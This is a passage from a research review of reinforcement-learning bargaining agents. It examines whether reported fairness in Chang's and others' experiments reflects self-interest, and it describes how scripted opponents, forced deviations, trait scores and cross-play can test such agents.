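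The training method also gives the accepting side no way to learn the value of carrying out a threat, because its reward comes only from the current negotiation. If it refuses until the deadline, it gets −1, and the update makes refusal less likely, even if the offering side becomes more generous in the next negotiation. By contrast, better offers in later negotiations did reinforce refusal for the patient Q-learners and for responders with a reputation in Nowak and colleagues' model.

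Failed negotiations could still make offers fairer because the two sides lose different amounts. In an example where a deal gives the offering side 5.5 points and the accepting side 1.5, failure leaves the offering side 6.5 points worse off than the deal would, and the accepting side 2.5. The offering side therefore has the stronger reason to change, and it may raise its offers before the accepting side learns to stop refusing.

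*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2020) reports a related effect. Two networks claim cells of a grid by moving over them, and both get −1 if one enters a cell that the other has claimed. Schmid and colleagues varied how much weight each network gave to its worst outcomes, and the more weight a network gave them, the smaller its share tended to be.

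### Who can propose, and how often the result occurs

Whether an offer departs from self-interest depends on the rules of the three-item game. Chang calls the two sides the offering network and the accepting network, which suggests that only one side makes proposals, but also writes that refusals force a fairer counter-offer. If only one side can propose, a selfish accepting side gets almost nothing, so any substantial concession needs an explanation.

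When the two sides alternate offers, selfish play already gives the responder a good share. With a single good and a discount factor of 0.95, the responder should get 67% if there are 20 rounds of offers and 29% if there are 19. A responder whose share rises from almost nothing to a third during training might just have learned the value of a counter-offer, which it can credibly threaten to make.

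Chang acknowledges that the experiments in the thesis use only one pair of value lists. The networks can memorize a particular division, so the result does not show that they would divide items fairly if the values were different. Chang also mentions no random seeds or repeated runs for self-play, which is a serious gap because identical Q-learners with the same settings can settle on different conventions. Chang reports the distance to the Nash point for play against scripted opponents but not for self-play.

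No published replication appears to fill these gaps. The recent fairness studies in Zheng and colleagues' 2026 review use Q-tables instead of networks. The closest test of Chang's idea is by Kamp, Liebman and Fish (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games*. They prove that two learners of the kind studied in Kamp and Fish's earlier paper always approach a Nash equilibrium in the ultimatum game, whatever strategies the learners start with.

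Their proof partly supports Chang, because it shows that a modest chance of refusal can sustain an even split. With 10 coins, if the responder never demands more than 5 and its chance of demanding 5 is above one sixth, the proposer earns more on average by offering 5 than by offering 4. Offering 5 guarantees the proposer 5 coins, while offering 4 gives it a less than five-sixths chance of 6 coins, which averages less than 5.

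However, the proof also shows that the responder's highest demand never rises during training. A responder that begins by accepting every offer would therefore never learn to refuse any. If the same holds for networks, the refusals at epoch 1,600 must have come from something the ultimatum game lacks, such as the chance to wait for a later offer. Kamp and colleagues found that both credible and non-credible threats emerged in two-round games. But many of the equilibria in their simulations were unequal, so threats alone do not make an even split likely.

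### Visible proposals and free-form symbols

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had already trained networks on a more varied game in *Emergent communication through negotiation* when Chang described deep reinforcement learning for bargaining as unexplored. Two agents divide peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. The quantities and both agents' private values change every game, so the agents cannot memorise one division. They take turns proposing a split until one accepts, and both get nothing if they run out of turns.

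Cao and colleagues first set the limit at ten turns, but this let one agent wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept. They then drew the limit at random, between four and ten turns, so neither agent knew which offer would be last. They trained 20 pairs of agents from different random starting points, each on 500,000 batches of 128 games.

The agents had two communication channels. The first showed each agent the other's proposed division, and the second carried strings of symbols with no built-in meaning, which the agents could have turned into a language. Agents in selfish pairs were each rewarded for their own items, while agents in prosocial pairs both received the sum of the two payoffs. The table gives the joint payoff as a fraction of the largest possible.

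| Agents | Proposals only | Symbols only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

When selfish agents could see each other's proposals, each received more than half of what the whole collection was worth to it, and their average fractions were roughly equal. This equality is more informative than equality between identical copies, because the two agents were separate networks and the same one always moved first. However, it is an average over many games.

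In one of their negotiations, the agents bargained over five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8 points, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. B first asked for four peppers and two cherries, then gave up one of the cherries, which cost it 3 points and gave A 7. The last proposal was worth 37 points to A and 35 to B, out of a largest possible combined total of 77. The two scores were nearly equal, but A would receive 49% of the value it placed on the whole collection and B would receive 61%.

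Selfish agents that could exchange only symbols did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. They mostly repeated a single symbol, and which of the two got all the items varied at random. Cao and colleagues point to the theory of cheap talk, which covers messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and don't bind the sender. When interests conflict enough, a selfish agent gains by misrepresenting what it wants, so the other learns to ignore its messages. The prosocial agents had no reason to mislead each other. One agent in each pair learned to signal its values, which Cao and colleagues could recover from the messages with 81% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance.

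However, closing the proposal channel changed more than the type of message, because agents still made proposals but their partners could not see them. An agent could not tell a greedy proposal from a generous one, so it could not refuse only the greedy ones, and proposers had little reason to moderate their demands. The difference between the channels may therefore reflect the importance of informed refusal as much as that of language.

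Later results suggest that selfish agents struggle to invent a language but can benefit from one they already share. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), Jaques and colleagues also found that cheap talk failed among self-interested learners in other games. But in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language models with competing goals achieved 63.2% of the possible joint payoff when they could talk and 18.0% when they could not. These figures measure efficiency, not how evenly the models divided the gains.

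Cao and colleagues also tested how selfish agents treat generous partners. They trained one agent with a community of ten others, either one or five of them prosocial, and then measured its payoff against the prosocial ones. When a selfish agent could identify its partners, it obtained at least 95% of what the whole collection was worth to it. Two selfish agents had divided the items roughly evenly. The even division therefore depended on the partner's resistance rather than on a stable tendency to be fair.

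### Sharing the savings from joint deliveries

Game theory predicts that selfish bargainers will share equally in some games. Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to play one such game in *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*. Three delivery companies can drive less in total by serving one another's customers, and they bargain over who works together and how to divide the savings.

In each round, a random draw selects one company to propose a group and a division. If anyone in the group refuses, another draw selects the next proposer, and the value of future savings falls by 5%. Suppose that all three companies always join and expect an average of one third each. Refusing is then worth 0.95 × 1/3, or 31.7%, so the proposer must offer each of the others at least that much and can keep at most 36.7%. The threat to refuse is credible because the company that refuses may be the next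 to propose.

Mak and colleagues also removed the advantage of making the last offer. Training games stopped after ten rounds, but agents that had not agreed by then received the payoff they could expect from continuing, instead of zero. Extending the limit to 30 rounds made little difference. Many training games started in a later round, so the agents kept practising situations they would otherwise have stopped reaching.

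Across ten independent runs, proposers at first claimed up to 90% of the savings. Responders then learned to refuse and wait for a chance to propose, which led proposers to offer more. By the end, the agents shared the savings about equally and agreed after an average of 1.03 rounds. This sequence of greed, refusals and fairer offers resembles Chang's, but here a responder that refuses can earn more within the same negotiation, so ordinary reward learning is enough to teach it to refuse.

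Mak and colleagues report an accuracy of 77%, which is how often an agent proposed the group that would have earned it the most, and a gap of 3.9%, which is the average value lost by proposing a different one. Neither figure measures equality. A simple program that always proposed an equal division among all three companies had an accuracy of 62% and a gap of 8%. The networks did better because they learned when to leave a company out.

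Leaving a company out can be wasteful and unfair. In one of the paper's examples, all three companies can save 0.88 together, while companies 1 and 2 can save 0.76 without company 3. If every group divides its savings equally, companies 1 and 2 each get more by leaving company 3 out. The Shapley value, a common standard of fairness, instead gives each company the average amount it adds to the savings across every order in which the companies could join.

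| Division | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all three | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Equal shares for companies 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Shapley value | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

Mak and colleagues call the learned outcomes fair because they correlate well with the Shapley values (R² = 0.76). However, equal sharing within a group can still be unfair to those outside it. In this example, self-interested companies favour a division that wastes 0.12 and gives nothing to company 3, whose Shapley value is 0.08.

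### Successors with other goals

Newer work on trained negotiators mostly measures how well they play. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a network to maximise its own payoff in a game of alternating offers. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains networks to divide several items with private values, using only records of past games. It evaluates them by regret, the amount a player could gain by changing its strategy. Regret can be zero whether the division is 9–1 or even, so low regret is not evidence of fairness.

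In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tried to change how selfish learners treat each other. They modified Cao and colleagues' game by making the values public and letting agents bid any amount for each item. Agents trained with a standard method learned to bid high for every item and earned little against one another. In the original game, the same kind of self-interested reward had led to roughly equal shares.

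Duque and colleagues' remedy is a form of opponent shaping, which takes into account how an agent's actions change what the other learner learns. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average. The method replaces the agent's own advantage with

own advantage + weight × (sum of own past advantages) × partner's advantage.

Suppose the weight is 0.5, the agent's past advantages add up to 2, and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. The adjusted value is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If its past advantages add up to −2 instead, the adjusted value is −4, and the agent becomes less likely to help.

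In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this rule produced behaviour close to tit-for-tat, and it also improved results in the bargaining game. The agents still pursue their own long-term payoff, but the reciprocity comes from a term the researchers added to the training method.

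## Testing traits against tit-for-tat and other scripted opponents

When two networks learn together, a generous offer may come from the proposer's habits or from the responder's refusals. A scripted opponent removes part of this uncertainty because its rule is known and never changes. If two agents get different results against the same script, the difference comes from the agents or from chance.

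A scripted opponent follows the same rule against every agent, but its moves may differ. Tit-for-tat, for example, may cooperate throughout with one agent and keep defecting against another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 13 scripts, so that all the language models it compares face the same opponents. One script moves at random and another forgives 10% of defections, although the paper calls the scripts deterministic. Comparisons that use those two need many repeated games.

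Chang used scripted opponents to look for three traits in bargaining networks: the ability to use an opponent's weaknesses (exploitation), to play against different opponents (adaptation), and to work with another agent towards fairer and more efficient results (cooperation). Chang tested exploitation with opponents that concede over time, and adaptation by varying how fast they concede and how fast the surplus shrinks. Chang tested cooperation with two kinds of tit-for-tat, alongside self-play. A purely selfish learner could show all three traits, since cooperating is sometimes the most profitable reply.

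### Opponents that concede with time

In each round t, a time-based opponent insists on a fraction of its highest possible payoff:

u(t) = P_min + (P_max − P_min) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/c)),

where T is the deadline, P_max and P_min are the most and the least it will insist on, and c is the concession factor. Rules of this type go back to Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*. In Chang's experiments the fraction falls from 1 to 0 over 20 rounds. By round 10, an opponent with c = 1 insists on half, one with c = 0.3 still insists on 90%, and one with c = 5 insists on only 13%.

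The learner can't speed up this schedule, so it only has to decide how long to wait. With a single good and a game discount of δ, a deal in round t is worth (t/T)^(1/c) × δ^t to the learner. This is highest when 1/(ct) + ln δ = 0, so the best time to accept is

t = −1 / (c × ln δ),

or the deadline if that comes first. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the best time is between rounds 9 and 10. Doubling c halves the wait.

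Chang's acceptance network adapted only roughly to these differences. Its timing was off by an average of one round against an opponent with c = 10, but by nearly 12 rounds at c = 0.95. Chang found that timing errors were larger where the payoff curve was flatter, because a flat curve gives the learner little information about which round is best.

The network receives only the current offer and the round number, but these are enough to tell time-based opponents apart. In round 6, an opponent with c = 1 offers 30% of a single good, while one with c = 0.3 offers less than 2%. Adapting to such opponents therefore requires no memory of earlier offers.

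When the network made the offers, it learned to propose deals that the opponent would refuse until late in the game. Against an opponent with c = 1 and no discounting, the highest-scoring version averaged 5.05 of its 6 possible points, after about 15 rounds. The network clearly exploited this opponent. Many of the deals were close to (5, 3) because of the structure of the three-item game. The opponent lowers its demand by 0.3 points a round and reaches 3 points in round 10. Until then, the network can gain at least 0.3 points from each round it waits. Beyond (5, 3), each further point for the network takes 3 from the opponent, so waiting another round gains the network only 0.1 points.

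The way an opponent concedes can also make a selfish learner look fair. In another test, the network only decided when to accept, and the game discount was 0.94. An opponent choosing at random among divisions that met its demand produced the wasteful deals mentioned earlier, which averaged 1.64 points from the Nash point. When the opponent instead gave up the items it valued least first, the average distance fell to 0.46 and no value was wasted.

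The network accepted these more efficient offers after 5.7 rounds on average, when the opponent insisted on about 4.3 points and could offer about 3.7. The network would have earned its highest discounted payoff by accepting in round 9 or 10, with a division of (4.7, 3.3) or (5, 3). The nearly even deals therefore resulted from the opponent's schedule and the network's early acceptance, and they aren't evidence that the network was concerned for the opponent.

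### Two kinds of bargaining tit-for-tat

Relative tit-for-tat responds to the other side's concessions in proportion. For each item separately, it calculates

new demand = previous demand × (learner's earlier offer / learner's latest offer),

where an offer is the share of the item that the learner leaves to the tit-for-tat agent. Suppose the learner first offers 20% of an item and then 25%. If the tit-for-tat agent was demanding 90%, it now demands 0.8 × 90 = 72%. If the learner goes back to offering 20%, the demand returns to 72 × 1.25 = 90%.

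Because the rule responds to the ratio between successive offers, it concedes too much in return for small concessions from a very low starting point. A learner that offers 1%, then 2%, then 4% lowers the demand from 90% to 45% and then to 22.5%, unless the scripted agent has a high enough minimum demand. A learner rewarded only for its own share has an incentive to find this weakness.

In Chang's test, which had no discounting, the tit-for-tat agent made an offer, and the network either accepted it or made a counter-offer. The network's bids moved to the corner of the frontier where it takes items two and three, for a division of (5, 3), and its payoff rose above 3. But only the network could accept, so each deal was one of the tit-for-tat agent's offers rather than one of the network's bids. Chang notes that the tit-for-tat agent's offers moved away from the Pareto frontier.

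The waste comes from repaying concessions item by item. The network gives up item one, which it values least, and the tit-for-tat agent responds by giving up the same item, which it values most. The tit-for-tat agent could give the network 3 points efficiently by handing over item three and losing only 1 point itself. If it hands over items one and two instead, it loses 5 points and the result is (3, 1).

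Bayesian tit-for-tat avoids this waste by also estimating what the other side values. Chang adapted it from an agent that reached the finals of a 2011 negotiation competition. *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) describes that agent. Baarslag and colleagues distinguish four possible rules, because an agent can measure the other side's concession by either side's payoff, and can measure its own repayment by either side's payoff. Their agent uses its own payoff for both, because it can only estimate the other side's. Among the offers that would repay the concession, it picks the one it estimates the other side values most.

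Chang's version estimates the network's values from its demands. It scales each demand so that the three shares add up to 1, averages the scaled demands and multiplies the result by 6. If the network's true values are (1, 2, 3) and it always demands all of items two and three, the estimate is (0, 3, 3). The tit-for-tat agent's own values are (3, 2, 1), so item three still appears to give the network the most value relative to what the agent gives up, followed by item two. The estimate is therefore inaccurate but good enough to keep the agent's offers on the frontier.

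Against this opponent, the network played randomly at first. By epoch 1450 it was reaching deals near the Nash point, (4, 4), in about four moves. Chang concludes that the network exploits simple opponents and cooperates with more sophisticated ones.

The network's own bids are weaker evidence of cooperation, because they drifted towards the same (5, 3) corner against both opponents. The main difference was in the offers it received, which were wasteful from relative tit-for-tat and efficient from Bayesian tit-for-tat. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of estimating values, because only the Bayesian test used a discount, and Chang attributes the quick deals in that test to the discount.

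The deals near (4, 4) also don't show that the network aimed for an even division. Baarslag and colleagues warn that a simple version of their rule is far too nice, because an agent using it gives up half its payoff to an opponent that offers it half. In the three-item game, a bid of (5, 3) offers the tit-for-tat agent half of its 6 points, and an agent that fully reciprocated would offer (5, 3) in return. The network might have got more than 4 points by waiting, but because the surplus was shrinking, an earlier deal may have been worth more.

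The competition agent avoids being too nice by aiming for its estimate of the Nash point. If the other side has moved 70% of the way there, the agent makes an offer 30% short of that point from its own side. A selfish learner could reach an even deal with this agent because the script leads the learner there.

Chang noted in 2020 that researchers had no library of bargaining strategies comparable to the one for the prisoner's dilemma. But ready-made opponents exist, such as NegMAS's *NaiveTitForTatNegotiator*, which has an adjustable "kindness" setting. At zero it plays standard tit-for-tat, and higher values make it concede faster. Raising the setting in steps would show how readily an opponent has to concede before a trained agent starts to exploit it.

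### Training against tit-for-tat and testing against it

Chang's networks trained for up to 5,000 epochs against the tit-for-tat agents, so any cooperation they showed could be a learned best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a learning discount factor of γ, always cooperating with tit-for-tat is worth 3/(1 − γ). Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, which is worth 5/(1 − γ²). Constant cooperation beats alternating if γ is above 2/3, and beats constant defection if γ is above 1/2.

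A patient, selfish learner that explores enough should learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat. A less patient one, with a discount factor of γ = 0.6, would do best by alternating between defection and cooperation. Doing well against tit-for-tat shows that a learner has found a profitable reply, but not how it would treat other opponents.

To test an agent for a behavioural trait, researchers have to freeze its learning and play it against opponents it did not train with. Tit-for-tat is one of several such opponents. The next table gives the total scores from ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the agent's points first and the scripted opponent's second.

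| Agent | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30–30 | 30–30 | 0–50 |
| Always defects | 14–9 | 50–0 | 10–10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30–30 | 30–30 | 9–14 |
| Selfish best responder | 30–30 | 50–0 | 10–10 |

The selfish best responder knows each opponent's rule but not when the game will end, and it expects the game to last long enough that cooperating with tit-for-tat scores more than defecting. If it knew that round ten was the last, it would cooperate nine times and then defect, winning 32–27. A known ending can therefore reveal that an agent is selfish, but only through its final move.

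Against tit-for-tat, only the agent that always defects gets a different score; the selfish agent scores exactly the same as the two cooperative ones. Playing against an unconditional cooperator distinguishes the selfish agent from them, because it takes 50 points and leaves its opponent with none. Playing against an unconditional defector distinguishes the two cooperative agents from each other, since the one that always cooperates scores 0 and the one that plays tit-for-tat loses only the first round.

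The test with an unconditional cooperator can still miss a selfish agent that doesn't know the opponent's rule. The agent has to defect at least once to learn that the opponent won't retaliate, and if it has met only retaliating opponents, it may never try. One remedy is to force the agent to defect for a few rounds and then let it choose freely. If it returns to cooperating after seeing that defection earns 5 points without retaliation, caution is a less likely explanation.

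In bargaining, a responder that accepts every offer is the equivalent of the unconditional cooperator. The nearest equivalent of the defector is what Chang calls a hardliner, which always bids for its own maximum. A fair agent should offer the unconditional accepter a reasonable share and avoid giving everything to the hardliner.

### Reciprocating partners in Melting Pot

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) provides such tests, with more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. Researchers may train agents in a game however they like, but the agents then face unfamiliar partners without further training.

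In the two-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agents walk around a map and collect green items for cooperation and red ones for defection. When they interact, each player's share of green items determines how cooperative it is. Both start with one item of each colour. If one player adds four green items and the other adds four red ones, the first is 5/6 cooperative and the second is 1/6 cooperative. Averaging the usual payoffs over these proportions gives the first player 0.69 points and the second 4.03.

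Trained agents usually interact more than 50 times in an episode. After 1,000 steps, the episode has a 10% chance of ending every 100 steps, so an agent can't plan a defection for the last meeting. The ten scenarios in this game use these partners:

- one that mostly cooperates, one that mostly defects, and a random choice between the two;
- one that cooperates until the agent has defected once, and one that tolerates a single defection but not a second, after which both defect for good;
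- tit-for-tat, with and without occasional unprovoked defections;
- one that cooperates for a while and then switches to defecting;
- one that defects until the agent punishes it and then plays tit-for-tat, again with and without occasional unprovoked defections.

The last pair test whether an agent can persuade an exploitative partner to change, which the ten-round table leaves out. An agent that always cooperates never changes the partner's behaviour, while one that always defects does change it but can't benefit. To do well, the agent has to punish first and then start cooperating.

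Looking for weaknesses is risky with partners that can stop cooperating for good. The more tolerant partner doesn't punish a single defection, but the stricter one never cooperates again after it. Agapiou and colleagues therefore recommend that if an agent doesn't know its partner's rule, it should cooperate first and defect only in return. A purely selfish agent could adopt this policy out of caution.

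The main score in Melting Pot is the average reward of the agents being tested. Against the unconditional cooperator, an agent scores highest by defecting every time, so one that declines to exploit its partner scores lower. To learn about fairness from these scenarios, researchers also need the partner's reward. Agapiou and colleagues suggest reporting it as a secondary measure, along with the inequality among the partners when there are several.

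Tit-for-tat doesn't teach steady cooperation in every game in the collection. In Chicken, two cooperating players get 3 points each, but if only one cooperates, it gets 2 and the other gets 5. If both are aggressive, they get nothing. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that alternates between the two moves averages (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 points, compared with 3 for constant cooperation. The best reply is therefore to take turns, which also gives the tit-for-tat partner an average of 3.5.

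In a game closer to bargaining, two players choose between two options and get nothing unless their choices match. One option gives them (3, 2) and the other gives them (2, 3), so each player prefers a different one. If the partner copies the agent's last choice, the agent can keep choosing its favourite and get 3 points to the partner's 2. If the partner alternates between the options regardless of what the agent does, the agent's best reply is to alternate too, and both average 2.5. A selfish agent would therefore produce an unequal result with the copying partner and an equal one with the alternating partner.

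### Forcing a deviation

Researchers can sometimes test a pair of trained agents without a new opponent. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained Q-learners to set prices for two competing firms. The learners settled on prices above the competitive level and captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Learners that had failed to find the best price could also charge too much, so high prices alone were not evidence that the learners were deterring each other from price cuts.

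After training, Calvano and colleagues forced one learner to cut its price for a single period. The other kept following its learned strategy, and the first went back to its own in the next period. In more than 95% of cases, the other learner's reaction made the price cut unprofitable. Prices fell at first and then gradually returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods.

After both learners had settled on a price of 1.78, forcing one to cut its price led the other to lower its own by about 13%, whether the forced cut was to 1.74 or to 1.43. This differs from tit-for-tat, which would have copied the size of the cut. The learners also never retaliated permanently. Calvano and colleagues explain that random exploration during training would have trapped permanent retaliators in price wars, so only strategies that could restart cooperation were useful.

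Learners with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than they would have under competition. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that learners gave less weight to future profit, their share of the extra profit from monopoly pricing fell from over 80% to 16%. High prices thus depended on learners being able to punish and caring about future profit.

An equivalent test in bargaining would start with a pair that has settled on even splits. The experimenter would replace one even offer with a low one, then let the proposer return to its learned policy. The experimenter would record whether the responder refuses, for how long, and whether the proposer ends up worse off. If the responder accepts the low offer, the threat of refusal is not currently sustaining the even split.

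Chang's networks had no record of earlier offers, so they could pass only part of this test. They might refuse a low offer, but they couldn't penalise a proposer for it once the proposer had gone back to fair offers. They also couldn't play tit-for-tat, because they would need to compare two offers to recognise a concession.

### Scores for individual traits

Researchers can summarise an agent's reactions to scripted opponents as scores. The most common are niceness, retaliation and forgiveness, but their definitions vary. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) defines an agent as nice if it isn't the first to defect in a game. Retaliation is the share of the opponent's unprovoked defections after which the agent immediately defects. Forgiveness measures how readily the agent cooperates again after the opponent has defected, and the score falls if the agent keeps defecting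 once the opponent has gone back to cooperating.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) uses simpler definitions. An agent is nice if it cooperates in the first round, and it forgives a defection if it cooperates in the next round. Tit-for-tat always defects in that round, so its forgiveness score is zero, although Axelrod considered forgiveness one of its main strengths. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the definitions match.

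An opponent that defects once and otherwise cooperates is useful for measuring these traits. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) used one with GPT-4. The table below uses such an opponent in a ten-round game, where it defects only in round three. Forgiveness here is the fraction of rounds five to ten in which the agent cooperates. Exploitability comes from a separate game against an opponent that knows the agent's rule and the number of rounds. It is the most this opponent can earn above the 30 points from mutual cooperation.

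| Agent | Niceness | Retaliation | Forgiveness | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Always defects | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Defects for good after one defection | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that always defects gets a perfect retaliation score without reacting to its opponent. Fontana and colleagues also measure "troublemaking", how often an agent defects without provocation, and this agent gets the maximum score on that too. An agent is really retaliating only if it defects more often after a defection than after cooperation.

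Calvano and colleagues measure something close to exploitability. They compare what each learner earns with what it would earn from the best possible reply to the other's final strategy. The shortfall averaged 0.2% in situations that the learners reached and 1.8% across all possible situations, so a cleverer opponent could have gained very little more. But an agent can be exploited even when its opponent's shortfall is small. When a constant defector meets a constant cooperator, the defector has no shortfall because it already earns the maximum of 50 points, while the cooperator earns nothing. Researchers should therefore also report what the exploited side earns.

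*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) scores whole strategies instead of individual reactions, based on how well a strategy does against itself, how safe it is against defectors and whether it gives its partner a reason to cooperate. In the ten-round game, tit-for-tat's partner earns 30 points by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting, so the incentive to cooperate is 16 points. An unconditional cooperator's partner earns 30 points by always cooperating and 50 by always defecting, so the incentive is −20. The paper's own agent adapts tit-for-tat to complex games by reacting to how a partner's moves affect payoffs, much as the Bayesian bargainer measures concessions by their value.

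Adaptation is harder to score because researchers need to know what a good adjustment would be. Singh and colleagues changed the opponent's rule mid-game and counted how many rounds the players took to recover. Language models took 3.7 rounds and ten human participants took 5.4. However, success in the recovery curves means returning to the earlier level of cooperation, which would be a failure to adapt if the new opponent always defects.

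The paper's results are also inconsistent. Its introduction describes the models as slower to adapt than people. Its discussion reports that people cooperated more after the switch, but its table lists 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the models. Against fixed opponents, it reports that the models cooperated 81.4% of the time and averaged 4.25 points a round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points, so the two figures can't describe the same rounds. Switching opponents is a useful idea, but these numbers are poor evidence about who adapts better.

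### Inferring a strategy from play

Researchers can test which known rule best matches an agent's moves instead of scoring traits one at a time. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares agents' moves in ten-round games with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. It records whether one rule, several or none fit, and how many moves violate the closest rule.

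Several rules often fit because they prescribe the same moves. If both sides cooperate for ten rounds, the agent could be following any of the four rules except constant defection. In ambiguous cases, the paper uses a neural network trained on artificial games. The network identifies the rule 98.5% of the time in games like those it trained on, and 93.6% of the time in games with a kind of random error it hasn't seen. These figures apply to agents that follow one of the four rules. A language model may not, and according to the paper, the method shows which rule the model's play resembles, not which strategy the model actually uses.

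*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also uses classifiers trained on noisy games. It defines an agent's "intention" as a rule that turns the history of play into a move. This definition is deliberately limited to behaviour, so researchers can say that an agent acts like tit-for-tat without claiming that it wants to reward or punish anyone.

A different method estimates how common each rule is across many games. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies it to people playing against AI. It uses six candidate rules rather than a longer available list of 24, because the games were short and with too many candidates the method can fit chance patterns or fail to distinguish similar rules.

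A short game can be enough to identify an agent's rule if the tester's moves are well chosen. Suppose an agent follows one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or cooperate until the first defection and then defect for good. The tester cooperates in round one, defects in round two and cooperates in round three. By round four, the tester can identify the rule from the agent's moves.

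| Agent's rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Defect for good after one defection | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

If the tester had cooperated throughout, three of the four rows would be identical no matter how long the game lasted. If the agents made mistakes, the tester would have to repeat the sequence and update the probability of each rule. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a scripted player that tracks these probabilities for the same four rules.

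An agent may also recognise its opponent's rule and still respond badly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests recognition separately by showing a language model the history of a game and asking how likely the opponent is to choose each move. In the sample game from the paper's prompt, one of the model's two moves earns more whatever the opponent does. The model could therefore play perfectly without having learned anything about its opponent, and only its predictions would reveal this.

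Bargaining offers can take many more than two values, but a similar test can separate time-based concession from tit-for-tat. Both kinds of agent lower their demands while the other side is conceding, so they can look alike. If the tester stops conceding in round 10 of 20, a time-based agent with c = 1 keeps lowering its demand, from 50% of its maximum to 25% by round 15. Relative tit-for-tat stops conceding once it has matched the tester's last concession.

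## Play between agents trained apart, and with people

Scripted opponents follow rules that researchers chose, but an agent that bargains for a company would meet people and other developers' agents with their own habits. Two agents can each reach fair deals with their own copies and still fail to do so with each other because they learned different conventions.

In the three-item game, no deal is worth 2 points to the first side and 3 to the second. Suppose one developer's agents always divide the points equally, 4 each, while another's use equal relative gains, which gives the first side 3.2 and the second 4.8. If an equal-split agent in the first seat meets an equal-gains agent in the second, they demand 8.8 points in total when only 8 are available, so they reach no deal and get 2 and 3. In the opposite seats they ask for 3.2 and 4, reach a deal and leave 0.8 points unclaimed. Both problems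 appear in cross-play, where separately trained agents meet for the first time, but not in self-play, where each kind of agent reaches efficient deals with its own copies.

### Normative disagreement

Stastny and colleagues call this kind of clash normative disagreement, meaning that the two sides follow different but defensible principles for choosing among deals that benefit both. They studied it in a repeated version of their game with two options. If both players choose the same option, they receive (4, 1) for the first or (2, 2) for the second, and if their choices differ, they receive nothing. An impartial developer could train an agent to aim for either the first option, which has the larger total, or the second, which is more equal.

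One training method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, extends tit-for-tat to games where no single move counts as "cooperate". The developer picks a criterion, such as the sum of the payoffs, and trains a pair of policies to maximize it, along with a separate punishment policy. During play, the agent follows its half of the cooperative pair. It compares each of its partner's moves with the move the cooperative policy would have made, and calculates how much the partner gained by deviating. If it detects a defection, it simulates up to 20 steps ahead to decide how long to follow the punishment policy, and cooperates again after that.

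The other method was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an early form of opponent shaping that has no explicit fairness criterion.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with LOLA or approximate tit-for-tat generally cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In the game with two options, LOLA pairs from different training runs settled on different options, so agents trained apart could fail to coordinate even though they used the same algorithm. With approximate tit-for-tat, performance fell slightly when agents trained apart had the same criterion and sharply when they had different ones.

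Tit-for-tat cannot resolve this disagreement, because it reacts only to a partner that gains by deviating. If one agent expects (4, 1) and its partner insists on the other option, the partner gets 0 instead of 1. The agent therefore detects no defection, and the two can keep failing to coordinate indefinitely.

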